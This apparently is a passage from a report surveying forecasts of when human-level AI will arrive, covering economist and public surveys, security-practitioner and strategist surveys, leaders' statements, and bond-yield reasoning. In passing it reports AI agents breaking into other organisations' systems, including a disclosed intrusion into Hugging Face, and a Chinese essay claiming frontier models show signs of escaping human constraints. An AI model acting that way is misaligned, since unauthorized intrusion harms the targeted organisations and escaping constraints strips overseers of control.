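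The result holds for the economists surveyed, but it doesn't settle the wider argument. They expected growth by 2030 of 3.3% with rapid AI progress and 2.6% with moderate progress, so even a large disagreement about the chance of rapid progress could barely change their growth forecasts. That chance would matter far more to the forecast of someone who thinks rapid progress would bring 30% growth, a figure some economists have discussed. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include people with the most extreme views.

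The scenarios also stop in 2030. If two economists agree about AI in 2030 but disagree about what it will be able to do in 2045, the method counts any resulting difference in their 2050 forecasts as a disagreement about AI's effects. Karger and colleagues note that people may also have imagined different abilities under the same label, though the written explanations suggest this was a minor problem.

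The paper still gives a good reason not to infer people's AI timelines from their economic forecasts.

In February 2026 the institute gave the LEAP panel a shorter version of the survey. Karger and colleagues found that the panel's experts thought rapid progress was more likely than the respondents to their own survey had. The table shows the median probability each group gave the rapid scenario.

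| Group | Chicago Fed study | LEAP, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 10% | 20% |
| AI industry and policy professionals | 15% | 23% |
| Computer scientists | not surveyed | 15% |
| Superforecasters | 10% | 15% |
| Public | 19% | 20% |

The panel answered later than most of the Chicago Fed study's respondents, so expectations may have risen in between, but the two samples also differ in other ways. The two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same, which would make sense if economists' views of growth depend little on how fast AI progresses. The computer scientists gave rapid progress a lower chance than the economists did, which again does not fit the stereotype of the sceptical economist.

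### Why the public is slower here

The public expects slower progress than the experts on most of the panel's questions, though its 20% in that table matches the economists' figure and exceeds the superforecasters'. In the first three waves, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the public's median implied less progress than the experts' in 71% of forecasts and more in 21%. For example, experts expected driverless cars to make 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, while the public expected 12%. Experts thought AI would assist with 18% of American work hours by then, compared with the public's 10%.

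The public sometimes forecasts faster progress than the experts. In the fourth wave, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the public expected that by 2031 three companies would each be worth $10 billion with no more than five employees, a year earlier than the experts expected. The two groups' forecasts also overlap a good deal. A randomly chosen expert gives a faster forecast than a randomly chosen member of the public only 16% more often than chance.

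Experts have moved towards earlier dates since 2016, but that alone can't explain why the public now gives later dates than experts. The panel's experts put AGI at 2050 or later, while the American public's combined forecast in 2018 gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2026. Either the public's views or the questions must also have changed.

The two surveys ask different kinds of questions, so the same lack of knowledge could make the public's forecasts look fast in one and slow in the other. Zhang and Dafoe asked for probabilities, and people with no idea may have said 50%, which produces a short timeline. The institute usually asks about something measurable and supplies background figures, such as the length of task AI can currently complete. Someone with no idea will probably name a figure a little above the present one, which produces a slow forecast.

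The scenario results fit this explanation. People who can't choose between three descriptions of the future may give each a similar probability, and in the Chicago Fed study the public spread its probability more evenly than the other groups did. Spreading it this way gives the rapid scenario a higher probability than most specialists would give it. Karger and colleagues also suspect that their respondents, including the experts, relied too much on the historical data shown next to the questions. Specialists who know how quickly AI has been improving have more reason to depart from those data.

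Dislike of AI is a less convincing explanation of the public's low forecasts. Only 42% of the public expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts, so some people might give low forecasts to express disapproval. But they would then presumably give high forecasts for disasters. In the ninth wave, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the public gave a 35% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, while experts gave 62% and superforecasters 70%. The public seems to expect smaller effects from AI than specialists do, whether good or bad.

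The public's views may also have changed since 2018, perhaps because people have since used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The panel can't show whether they did, because it began in 2025 and has asked different questions. The different questions are enough to explain the reversal, so there is little reason to conclude that Americans now expect human-level AI later than they did in 2018.

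## Surveys of security and foreign-policy professionals

In 2025 and 2026, two think tanks asked security and foreign-policy professionals when AGI would arrive. One group, made up mostly of current and former US officials, gave a median of 2032. In the other, an international group of strategists, most expected AGI by 2036. Both forecasts are much earlier than the 2050 date given by experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in 2026. Both think tanks found respondents through professional networks, so the results may not hold for officials who pay little attention to AI.

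### A majority for AGI by 2036

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, surveys strategists and foresight specialists every year about the decade ahead. Aylward, Engelke and colleagues (2026) report in *Welcome to 2036* that 58% of the 447 people in the latest survey, conducted between November 14 and December 5, 2025, expected AGI by 2036. The researchers defined AGI as an AI system "matching or exceeding the cognitive abilities of human beings across any task".

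The respondents all came from the Atlantic Council's own network, according to its *Global Foresight 2036*. They were citizens of 72 countries, and about half were Americans. About three-quarters were men, and a similar share were over 50. They worked in companies, think tanks, universities, governments and international bodies.

The survey asked a yes-or-no question about one year, so it can't give a median date. If "expect" means "think more likely than not", the middle respondent's median was 2036 or earlier, on the border between a short and a medium timeline. The other 42% might have said 2037, 2060 or never, and the result doesn't show how confident the majority was.

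The strategists' answers can also change a lot in a year. In late 2024, 48% expected somebody to use a nuclear weapon within ten years, but a year later only 22% did. Nuclear war is much closer to most strategists' expertise than AI is, so the 58% figure for AI could prove just as unstable. The respondents may also hold some views that specialists have dropped. Most expected China to be the leading economic power by 2036, but two of the Atlantic Council's own economics staff replied that this was "very likely wrong" because forecasters had moved the date back after the pandemic.

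The organisation's technology staff also disagree about AGI. Graham Brookie, who leads its technology programmes, thinks it is highly likely that people will achieve it. Tess deBlanc-Knowles, a former government adviser on AI, doubts that more data and computing power will necessarily be enough. Their colleague Emerson Brooking expects progress to hit something like a ceiling soon.

### The security practitioners' best guess

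The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, asked a smaller group for dates. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) is based on 111 completed surveys received between April 30 and July 15, 2026. Of the respondents, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, with a median of ten years' service. They included former under secretaries, retired generals and people who had worked for the National Security Council. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute, a co-author of the report, said her organisation had found such people very difficult to reach (quoted in Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*).

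The survey used the term "AGI-like systems" for future AI with "human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains". Respondents gave the years by which they thought the chance of such systems would reach 10%, 50% and 90%.

| Result | Year or share |
|---|---|
| Median year for a 50% chance (the "best guess") | 2032 |
| Median year for a 90% chance | 2040 |
| Share whose best guess was 2032 or earlier | 63% |
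| Share whose best guess was 2035 or earlier | 80% |
| Median year for the step from AGI to superintelligence | 2038 |

The 2040 figure comes from the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), a press release about the survey. Twenty respondents thought the step to superintelligence would never happen.

Seventeen respondents gave years in an impossible order, such as a 90% chance by an earlier year than a 50% chance, and two more gave all three years backwards. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues corrected the two reversed answers and kept only the best guess from each of the other 17. About one respondent in six therefore either misread a timeline question or wasn't thinking in probabilities, and their best guesses still count towards the published results.

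### A survey of 2035 with no date for AGI

The Council on Foreign Relations, another American think tank, surveyed foreign-policy experts from April 30 to June 16, 2026. Brandt and Segal report the 362 responses, mostly from people in North America, in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*. They asked who would be able to build "frontier AI" in 2035. Just over half (54%) expected dozens of countries and other actors to be able to build it, while 46% expected that ability to stay with two or three.

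These answers don't show when respondents expect AGI. "Frontier AI" means the most advanced systems at the time, so someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who thinks it will never arrive could both predict that two companies will lead in 2035. Many foreign-policy experts evidently will make detailed predictions about AI and power without deciding whether human-level AI will exist.

Only 39% of the Atlantic Council's respondents who rated their own knowledge claimed good or deep familiarity with technical developments in AI, compared with 73% for international relations. Among respondents aged 35 to 49, 61% expected frontier AI to stay concentrated, compared with only 32% of those aged 65 and over. If views on when AGI will arrive vary as much with age, a younger sample might have produced a quite different majority, though nobody knows in which direction.

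### Have elites settled on two to three decades?

Neither survey supports the idea that elites have settled on AGI arriving in two to three decades. In the security survey, 20% of best guesses fell after 2035, so at most 20% could fall between 2046 and 2056. The median respondent was 90% confident that AGI would arrive by 2040, which leaves a 10% chance that it arrives later or never. In the Atlantic Council survey, at most the remaining 42% could have expected AGI in two to three decades.

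In a canvassing of experts on AI's growing influence over human life, only 13% chose 20 to 30 years as the time AI would need to reach the milestone in question, according to Columbia Gorge News. This is weaker evidence because the milestone was loosely worded and the experts were not a sample of officials.

Researchers and mixed expert panels have given dates better described as two to three decades away. That range includes the panel's estimate of 2050 and the estimate of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence that published AI researchers gave in 2023. The panel's estimate assumes that AGI arrives this century, though, and without that assumption it may fall just outside the range.

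Most of the security practitioners and most of the strategists expect AGI within three decades, but the question is not settled in either group. Some of the security practitioners rejected AGI as a basis for policy, and one wrote that people were "vastly overestimating the gains" from current AI. Others thought a breakthrough was inevitable.

### Why their dates are earlier than the panel's

The security practitioners' median forecast is 18 years earlier than the expert panel's, though the Forecasting Research Institute was involved in both surveys. Timing can't explain the gap, because the security survey opened while the panel was still answering. Working in policy doesn't seem to explain it either. More than a third of the panel's experts were policy researchers, and experts from different professions gave similar forecasts in the panel's early waves.

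The wording of the probability questions explains little of the 18-year gap between the security practitioners and the panel. Removing the panel's assumption about this century would widen the gap. Some practitioners may have taken "best guess" to mean the single most likely year, which usually comes before the median. That could explain a few years of the gap but not all 18, because the median practitioner thought AGI 90% likely by 2040, while the panel's figures imply a chance of only about 20% by 2039.

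Definitions probably matter more. The security survey lacked the panel's strict tests of cost and professional performance. One respondent might have imagined a system that answers questions in every field as well as an educated adult, and another a system that could replace the staff of an embassy. "All domains" and the Atlantic Council's "any task" both sound demanding, but each respondent had to decide how literally to take them.

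The choice of respondents also favours early dates. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues recruited people through professional contacts and asked them to suggest others. They warn that people who consider AI an important policy issue are probably overrepresented. More than 93% of their respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% dealt with AI's risks and opportunities in their jobs. Officials who work on other subjects, such as trade or shipbuilding, might well give later dates or none.

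Non-response is a smaller worry than this selection of contacts. The institute invited 350 people, and about 89 of those who replied expected AGI by 2035, assuming that nearly all of them answered the question. If none of the 239 non-respondents shared that view, only a quarter of those invited would hold it, but if slightly more than a third did, it would still be the majority view. The non-respondents would therefore have to differ a great deal from the respondents to overturn the result among the people invited. This calculation doesn't cover the many officials who were never invited.

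The Atlantic Council's results fit this explanation. Its respondents were mostly generalists, and 58% expected AGI by 2036, while 80% of the more specialised security group expected it by 2035. Timing may also have contributed to the difference. The Atlantic Council's respondents answered at the end of 2025, when scepticism about early dates was common, and the security group answered after many experts had returned to earlier forecasts.

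### The sponsor's interest

The Future of Life Institute, which paid for the security survey, campaigns for controls on advanced AI. In October 2025 it published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely. Early dates for human-level AI make such measures look more urgent. That same month, the Institute for Security and Technology's *IST launches the AI Risk Barometer project* (2025) announced the research with the words "As we move toward artificial general intelligence". This wording assumed that AI was moving toward AGI before anyone was surveyed.

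The publicity also made one result sound more alarming than it was. The Institute for Security and Technology wrote in its press release that 33% of respondents expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years. In fact, 33% was the median probability that respondents gave, so the median respondent did not expect this to happen. The middle half of the answers ranged from 15% to 75%.

The dates themselves are less suspect. The Forecasting Research Institute advised on the questions, and asking for three probabilities is better practice than asking for one year. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also published comments from respondents who thought AGI was hype. The Atlantic Council, whose survey covers topics from NATO to fresh water and which has no particular need for an early AGI date, also found that a majority expected AGI within the coming decade. A sponsor's influence is more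 likely to show in who is invited and which results reach the headlines.

### Too few surveys to measure a trend

There are too few surveys to measure whether elites' dates for human-level AI have moved. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues knew of no earlier public data on what national security practitioners think about these questions. The Atlantic Council has run its survey for several years, but the previous edition, *Welcome to 2035* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2025), gave no AGI date among its ten main findings. The share of respondents who thought AI would have a positive effect on world affairs rose from 51% to 58% between the 2024 and 2025 editions, then slipped to 56%. These figures can't show whether dates have moved, because a strategist can become more or less hopeful about AI without changing when they expect it to reach human level.

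Surveys that ask legislators or business executives for a date are even rarer. The best sign that expectations have changed comes from security practitioners, several of whom remarked that their own forecasts had shortened in recent months. This is consistent with how specialist forecasters' timelines changed in early 2026, but a few volunteered comments can't show how much the whole group's forecasts changed or what they were before. It is plausible that officials used to expect AGI much later, but survey evidence hasn't established this.

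### Where the dates come from

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not report how each respondent arrived at a date, so the evidence about their sources is indirect. The most useful evidence comes from a question about the biggest gap in the security community's understanding of AI. Many respondents named a lack of technical expertise, especially among senior officials. They linked it to the government's dependence on AI vendors whose systems it cannot independently test. One described the policy community as "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Another feared that companies could use this ignorance to shape policy for their own profit.

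The respondents were describing the security community in general and presumably considered themselves better informed. Most used AI tools at least several times a week. Regular use gives them some sense of what AI can do today, but very little of what it will be able to do in 2032. To judge how fast AI is improving, officials need measurements over time. If the government can't make its own, they have to get them from AI companies or outside researchers and forecasters.

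Some of this information reaches officials through briefings and workshops. *AI National Security Scenarios*, a report on a workshop held by the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, recommends that governments prepare for a full range of futures, including AGI or superintelligence within five years. That is sound advice even if the chance of such rapid progress is small. But an official who hears "within five years" in one briefing after another may come to treat it as the central forecast.

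Shared sources would also explain why officials and forecasters agree. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that their respondents' dates are close to those of professional forecasters, and suggest that AI's abilities have improved so sharply that different groups have noticed. But of the two forecasts they cite, one comes from the AI Futures Project's model and the other from a Metaculus question about "weakly general" AI, a lower bar than human-level ability in all domains. If officials have read such forecasts, or heard about them from colleagues, their agreement with forecasters is not independent evidence for the dates.

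Recent events probably influenced the answers too. The survey opened soon after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills, and closed just before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Mauro quotes Tkeshelashvili as saying that readers should keep this timing in mind. The Mythos announcement may have helped produce the 2032 median, but news of the break-in came too late to affect it. Security officials can see AI's progress in cybersecurity for themselves, and they may have assumed that AI was advancing as quickly in fields they know less well.

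## What political and business leaders have said in public

Surveys of officials are too recent to show whether their expectations have changed, but public statements can, because leaders sometimes say what they used to expect. The clearest case is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive. In May 2025 she moved her expected date for human-level AI from 25 years away to one year away. Most other leaders have called AI enormously important or dangerous without saying when it will match people.

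### From 2050 to next year

Von der Leyen told the EU's annual budget conference on May 20 that when the EU designed its current budget in 2019 and 2020, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year." Both quotes are from the text the Commission distributed, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference* (2025).

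She was talking about the EU budget. The EU commits 90% of it in advance, and she wanted the next one to respond faster to surprises such as AI and natural disasters. She cited no evidence for either date, and in her next sentence she said it was impossible to know where innovation would lead by 2034, when the next budget period ends.

She also said only that AI would "approach" human reasoning, which it could do by solving logic problems nearly as well as a graduate while still being unable to do most office jobs. Some readers missed this qualification. The news service MLex, in *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), summarised her as claiming that AI would reach human-level reasoning by the next year.

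Her earlier date attracted less attention. It isn't clear who "we" were, or whether the Commission adopted a forecast of 2050. But the date is in line with the surveys of AI researchers available by then, which gave dates from about 2040 to the mid-2060s for a 50% chance of human-level AI. In 2020, a date of 2050 was on the border between a medium and a long timeline.

In February 2025, Commission President von der Leyen told heads of government at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. At the budget conference in May, she made almost the same forecast but changed "some" to "we", sharing the expectation she had earlier only reported.

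### Where the date came from

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, filed a freedom of information request to find out. Combs (2025) reports in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually disclosed that the line was based on statements by three chief executives: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

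On November 10 the group published an open letter from 73 scientists who asked von der Leyen to withdraw the statement. They called the executives' claims marketing "driven by profit-motive and ideology", according to peberanek's *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025). Within a week more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed, two of them report in *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025).

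The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI the following year, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. A spokesperson said its point was that AI was progressing faster than forecasts made five or ten years ago had predicted, so plans should not depend on them. This plausibly explains why von der Leyen mentioned AI in a speech about budgets, but it does not fit her words well, since "we expect this to happen already next year" is a prediction, even if what she predicted falls short of human-level AI.

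The signatories were right about the sources. All three executives gain when governments expect AI to advance quickly, and they did not agree with one another. By August 2025, Huang and Amodei were quarreling openly about AI's future, according to Fortune (2025). But a speaker's financial motive is a reason to look for other evidence and doesn't show that the forecast is false.

Better evidence was available in May 2025. Metaculus forecasters and published AI researchers had both moved their dates much earlier, but only to 2031 and 2047 respectively. Those shifts support the Commission's milder claim about older forecasts, but neither date supports 2026, although approaching human reasoning is an easier milestone than the ones either group was forecasting.

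Amodei is the most likely source of the 2026 date, because his October 2024 essay named that year as an early possibility for powerful AI. If von der Leyen's staff relied on that essay, the forecast became less cautious each time she used it. In February she said that some people expected it, and in May, speaking for the EU's executive, she said that "we" did.

The Commission's disclosure shows that von der Leyen took her date from AI companies, so her forecast is not independent support for Amodei's. Surveys can only suggest that officials in general do the same.

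Other European officials have talked about advanced AI in similar terms. Shrishak and Birhane quote the Commission's AI Continent plan, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence" but gives no year. They also quote Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, who said that machines are now more intelligent than people. He gave no evidence for this and endorsed Huang in the same speech.

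RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* gives the same audience a more careful forecast, that AI could plausibly match people at most economically useful cognitive work between 2030 and 2040, or even earlier. It recommends that the Commission's president order a report on how Europe should prepare. A range like that would have supported von der Leyen's argument just as well, because a budget that runs to 2034 needs room for surprises even if human-level AI is only fairly likely by then.

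### American advisers who doubted early dates

In the United States, two of President Trump's advisers were arguing in the opposite direction that summer. David Sacks, a technology founder and investor, was the White House's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency. On August 9, 2025, he wrote on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His target was a "rapid take-off", in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its rivals behind and quickly becomes a superintelligence. The post, which Marginal Revolution reproduced in *David Sacks is correct* (2025), cites three observations:

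- The leading models were getting similar scores on benchmarks.
- Companies kept overtaking one another with each release.
- Models were specialising, with some better at coding and others at mathematics.

Sacks accepted that progress was strong and added that the race was so dynamic that "this could change", Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025).

His observations are good evidence that no company had pulled far ahead, but they don't help much in predicting when AGI will arrive, because five closely matched companies could all build it in 2028. They also don't rule out a later take-off, since AI can't speed up its own development much until it can do a good deal of the research, and in August 2025 few people thought it could.

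Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further and wrote on Twitter that events had disproved the idea of AGI any time soon. Events in 2025 could not disprove a forecast for 2030, though disappointing models can make an early date less likely. Several specialist forecasters did move their dates back that year, but only by a year or two. Neither adviser named a year he considered realistic, and both posts are consistent with expecting AGI in 2035 or in 2080.

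The advisers' scepticism, too, may have come from Silicon Valley, where Sacks had worked. *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) reports that by August 2025 even Altman was calling the term "AGI" unhelpful, and that talk of AGI had gone out of fashion across Silicon Valley. Alternatively, Sacks and the companies may have reacted separately to the same models.

### Trump and Congress

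Trump has said a good deal about superintelligence without giving a date for it. He complained about the word "artificial" at a Washington summit in 2025, as TweakTown reported in *President Trump wants to rename 'Artificial Intelligence' to something else*. In a post on September 21, 2026, he called warnings that AI would kill people a "Hoax" and promised not to stifle something that would be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, or the Internet, itself". Raw Story's *Trump scoffs at AI apocalypse warnings and vows to hit the gas* (2026) quotes the post. Taken literally, this is a prediction of transformative AI at an unstated time.

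The next day he told the UN General Assembly that American government documents would now use the term "super intelligence". His reason was that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to Stan (2026) in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*. He also said that whoever won super intelligence would win, and claimed a large lead over China. A week later he signed an order to make the change, which the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes as the start of "The Era of Super Intelligence".

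The order binds only federal agencies (Stanciuc, *President Donald Trump says anyone using the term 'artificial intelligence'*, 2026), but it makes official language harder to interpret. Specialists use "superintelligence" for AI far beyond human ability, while federal documents now apply it to chatbots that people already use. A count of the word in government papers would show a huge jump at the end of 2026, but this would not be evidence of when officials expect human-level AI to arrive.

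Trump's tone on AI has changed, but it is unclear whether he has a timeline for it. In early November he was still praising AI's "riches", according to *Routed Trump Delivers Bizarre Lecture to 'Foolish' Leaders* (Porter, 2026). On November 20, the day after meeting China's president, Xi Jinping, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" and that the two countries would agree on joint guardrails, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). He may have said this because he thinks superintelligence is close, or because existing AI systems had broken into other companies' computers that summer.

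Insiders have warned Congress directly. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute held a forum in the Capitol on AGI and national security, which the federation describes in *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026). The Future of Life Institute also paid for the security survey, so the same campaigning organisation helped to bring AGI to policymakers' attention and to measure their views on it. A year after the forum, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told senators that Congress had about a year to act, and Kokotajlo testified two weeks later.

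The year Hinton gave is a deadline for legislation, which suggests that he thinks something dangerous could happen soon afterwards. Senators who repeat it or attend a forum on the subject haven't said when AGI will arrive, since they may only be preparing in case it arrives early.

### An intelligence explosion in Qiushi

In September 2026, after a week of American talk about AI destroying humanity, Chinese officials dismissed it as "fearmongering", according to the Straits Times column *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). The column describes a government more worried that people would use AI to tear society apart.

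Two months later, on November 16, the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, published an essay much closer to the American warnings. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026), roughly "How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance", appeared under the name Qing Yuan. Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival.

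These two claims come at the end of a long paragraph on risks that cross borders, after faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on city water and power systems, and autonomous weapons that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan presents loss of control as the most alarming of these risks, and uses the whole list to argue that no country can manage AI alone. The essay gives no year for an intelligence explosion and cites no forecast of one. The closest it comes to a timeline is a remark that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that the usual methods of assessment therefore can't predict the limits of their abilities.

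Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Jacquesthibs also describes more cautious readings. The essay may express the journal's view rather than a change of policy, and Qing Yuan doesn't call for AI development to slow down. Some Chinese readers also take the key term, 智能爆发, more loosely to mean a burst of intelligence, which need not involve AI improving itself.

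The passage was probably deliberate, since the journal's website repeated it word for word on November 27 in a shorter explainer, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (求是网, 2026). That supports Sheehan's view that the wording matters, but it doesn't show how soon anyone in the Party expects the danger. By then, the idea of AI improving itself had become familiar in China's AI industry. According to jacquesthibs, the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improving AI "a very plain idea". Chinese officials, like European ones, may be taking their expectations from the companies they oversee.

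### Executives, investors and the World Economic Forum

Business leaders outside the AI companies have been no more precise. Sacks, who made his career as a founder and investor, is the clearest example of someone who expects slower progress. Fortune placed him near Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, in the middle ground between Huang and Amodei. That comparison was mainly about AI's effect on jobs and the economy, so it includes no date for any of the four.

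Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, took the opposite position in September 2026, when he claimed that AGI is already here. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 statement against developing superintelligence, as did hundreds of other prominent people, including Prince Harry and the conservative activist Steve Bannon. Someone could sign because they expected superintelligence by 2030 or because they thought it unacceptable at any date, so a signature doesn't show when the signer expects it.

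These three people's statements can't show what most executives expect, because none of them runs a business that simply uses AI, such as a bank, a retailer or a factory. Sacks and Huang also had interests at stake, since Sacks was defending an administration that wanted light regulation, and Huang's sales depend on confidence in AI.

The World Economic Forum, best known for its annual meeting of politicians and executives in Davos, has set up a Global Future Council on Artificial General Intelligence as part of a network of over 700 experts from business, government, universities and civil society. In October 2025 the council published an introductory paper that covered "evolving timelines" for AGI, and in May 2026 it published a briefing paper on timelines and how policymakers should prepare.

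That paper mainly argues that uncertainty about when AGI will arrive keeps delaying action, and that policymakers should prepare for AGI instead of trying to predict its date. The council recommends planning for several scenarios and taking "no-regrets" actions, which are worthwhile whenever AGI arrives. A government that trains its own staff to test AI models, for example, would benefit even if AGI took another 40 years. But governments still need some view of the date, because some measures, such as replacing the income tax, would be urgently needed if AGI were coming in 2028 but very costly if it were decades away.

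In July 2026 the council argued that jumps in AI's abilities may show up in cybersecurity before they do on benchmarks, which would make hacking skill an early indicator of progress. Officials already watch cybersecurity closely, so they would not have to rely on AI companies' announcements for that evidence.

The council is only partly an elite body. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's AI safety institute. Insiders are again supplying much of the expertise when the council tells ministers and executives to take AGI seriously.

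### Naming a date or only calling for urgency

The table sets out the main statements. Only the first three include any indication of when the milestone arrives.

| Speaker | Date and audience | Milestone | Year named | Evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Von der Leyen | May 2025, EU budget conference | AI approaches human reasoning | 2026 | None in the speech; later, three chief executives' statements |
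| Wildberger | 2025, speech on digital sovereignty | Machines surpass human intelligence | Already happened | None |
| Huang | September 2026, public remarks | AGI | Already happened | No definition or test |
| Sacks | August 2025, post on X | Rapid take-off to superintelligence | None | Close competition between models |
| Trump | September 2026, social media post | Change bigger than the Industrial Revolution | None | None |
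| Qing Yuan | November 2026, Party journal | Intelligence explosion | None | Signs of models escaping constraints |

These statements do not show elites moving from long timelines to medium ones. Von der Leyen is the only leader in the table who gave both an old date and a new one, and her estimate moved from the border between long and medium timelines to a year away. Wildberger and Huang placed their milestones in the present. The others expressed excitement, alarm or doubt but gave no dates that would place them on a timeline. Sacks and Krishnan may well hold medium timelines, but they ruled out only the earliest dates.

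Leaders who expect AGI in two or three decades may attract less attention. A minister who expects it around 2045 has little reason to give a speech about something several elections away, and a newspaper has little reason to report the speech. Striking claims such as von der Leyen's get quoted and disputed. The lack of public statements predicting AGI in two or three decades is therefore only weak evidence that few leaders expect it then.

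Leaders also have good reasons to avoid dates. After von der Leyen named one, she faced a records request, an open letter and months of criticism. Because Trump named no date, he could call for both faster development and guardrails within two months without having to explain a change in forecast.

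## What bond prices imply about investors' expectations

Anyone who lends money for 30 years takes a view, at least implicitly, of what that money will be worth when it is repaid. Some economists therefore try to infer investors' AI timelines from the prices of long-term government bonds. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in an online essay that interest rates were much too low for investors to be expecting transformative AI soon. The essay later became an academic paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023).

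### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

If many investors expected AI to make them very rich or drive humanity extinct in ten years, interest rates would be higher in either case. People who expect to be very rich have little reason to save now, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then than it does today, and people who expect extinction have little reason to save at all. Both groups would rather spend their money now, or even borrow more, so few people would want to lend and borrowers would have to offer higher interest.

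It concerns the real interest rate, which is the rate after inflation. The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, known as TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are a fairly direct measure of real rates. Economists usually summarise what determines the real rate in one line:

r = ρ + γg

- r is the real interest rate per year.
- ρ (rho) is impatience, the rate at which people discount the future. It includes the yearly chance that they will not be alive to spend the money.
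- g is the yearly growth of consumption.
- γ (gamma) is how much people dislike uneven consumption. If γ is 1, becoming 1% richer makes an extra dollar worth about 1% less to them. If γ is 2, it makes the dollar worth about 2% less.

If ρ is 1%, γ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If AI raised growth to 30%, a common benchmark for an economic explosion, the rate would be 31%. A 5% yearly risk of extinction would instead raise ρ to about 6% and the rate to about 8%.

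### How much a low yield can rule out

Suppose everyone knows that growth will be 2% for 20 years and 30% for the ten years after that. The yield on a 30-year bond is the average of the yearly interest rates over its life, (20 × 3% + 10 × 31%) / 30, or about 12.3%. A ten-year bond would still yield 3%, because it matures before the boom begins.

Now suppose that investors give the boom only a 50% chance. To price the bond, they should average its value in each future. With continuous compounding, a promise of $1 in 30 years is worth 40.7 cents today if there is no boom and the yield is 3%, and 2.5 cents if there is a boom and the yield is 12.3%. The average is 21.6 cents, which corresponds to a yield of 5.1%. Averaging the two yields instead would wrongly give 7.7%.

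| Chance of the boom | Value today of $1 in 30 years | 30-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40.7 cents | 3.0% |
| 10% | 36.8 cents | 3.3% |
| 50% | 21.6 cents | 5.1% |
| 90% | 6.3 cents | 9.2% |
| 100% | 2.5 cents | 12.3% |

The yield rises slowly at first because the bond keeps its full value if the boom doesn't come. Even a 50% chance of extinction, which would make the bond worthless, would raise the yield only to 5.3%. A yield near 3% is therefore strong evidence that investors do not consider a boom or a catastrophe nearly certain. But the yield would be about the same whether investors gave either outcome a 10% chance or had never thought about it.

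Chow and colleagues used a fuller model in which transformative AI can arrive in any year. When it does, there is a 15% chance that it causes extinction and an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30%. The table shows how much various forecasts made at the end of 2022 would add to the 30-year real yield.

| Chance of transformative AI | Addition to the 30-year yield |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 points |
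| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

The last two rows assume that the yearly chance stays the same after the forecast date, so 50% by 2032 becomes almost 90% by 2052. They therefore show much larger effects than the simpler example, which uses a single 50% chance. Changing the risk of extinction has surprisingly little effect on the model's yield. Under the 45% forecast, the yield is 5.8% if AI is certain to be safe and 6.3% if it is certain to be fatal.

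The actual 30-year real yield at the end of 2022 was 1.6%, and no real yield in the essay's data had ever gone above 5%. Chow and colleagues concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" timelines of ten years or less, and that they did not seem to put particularly high odds on transformative AI even within 30 to 50 years.

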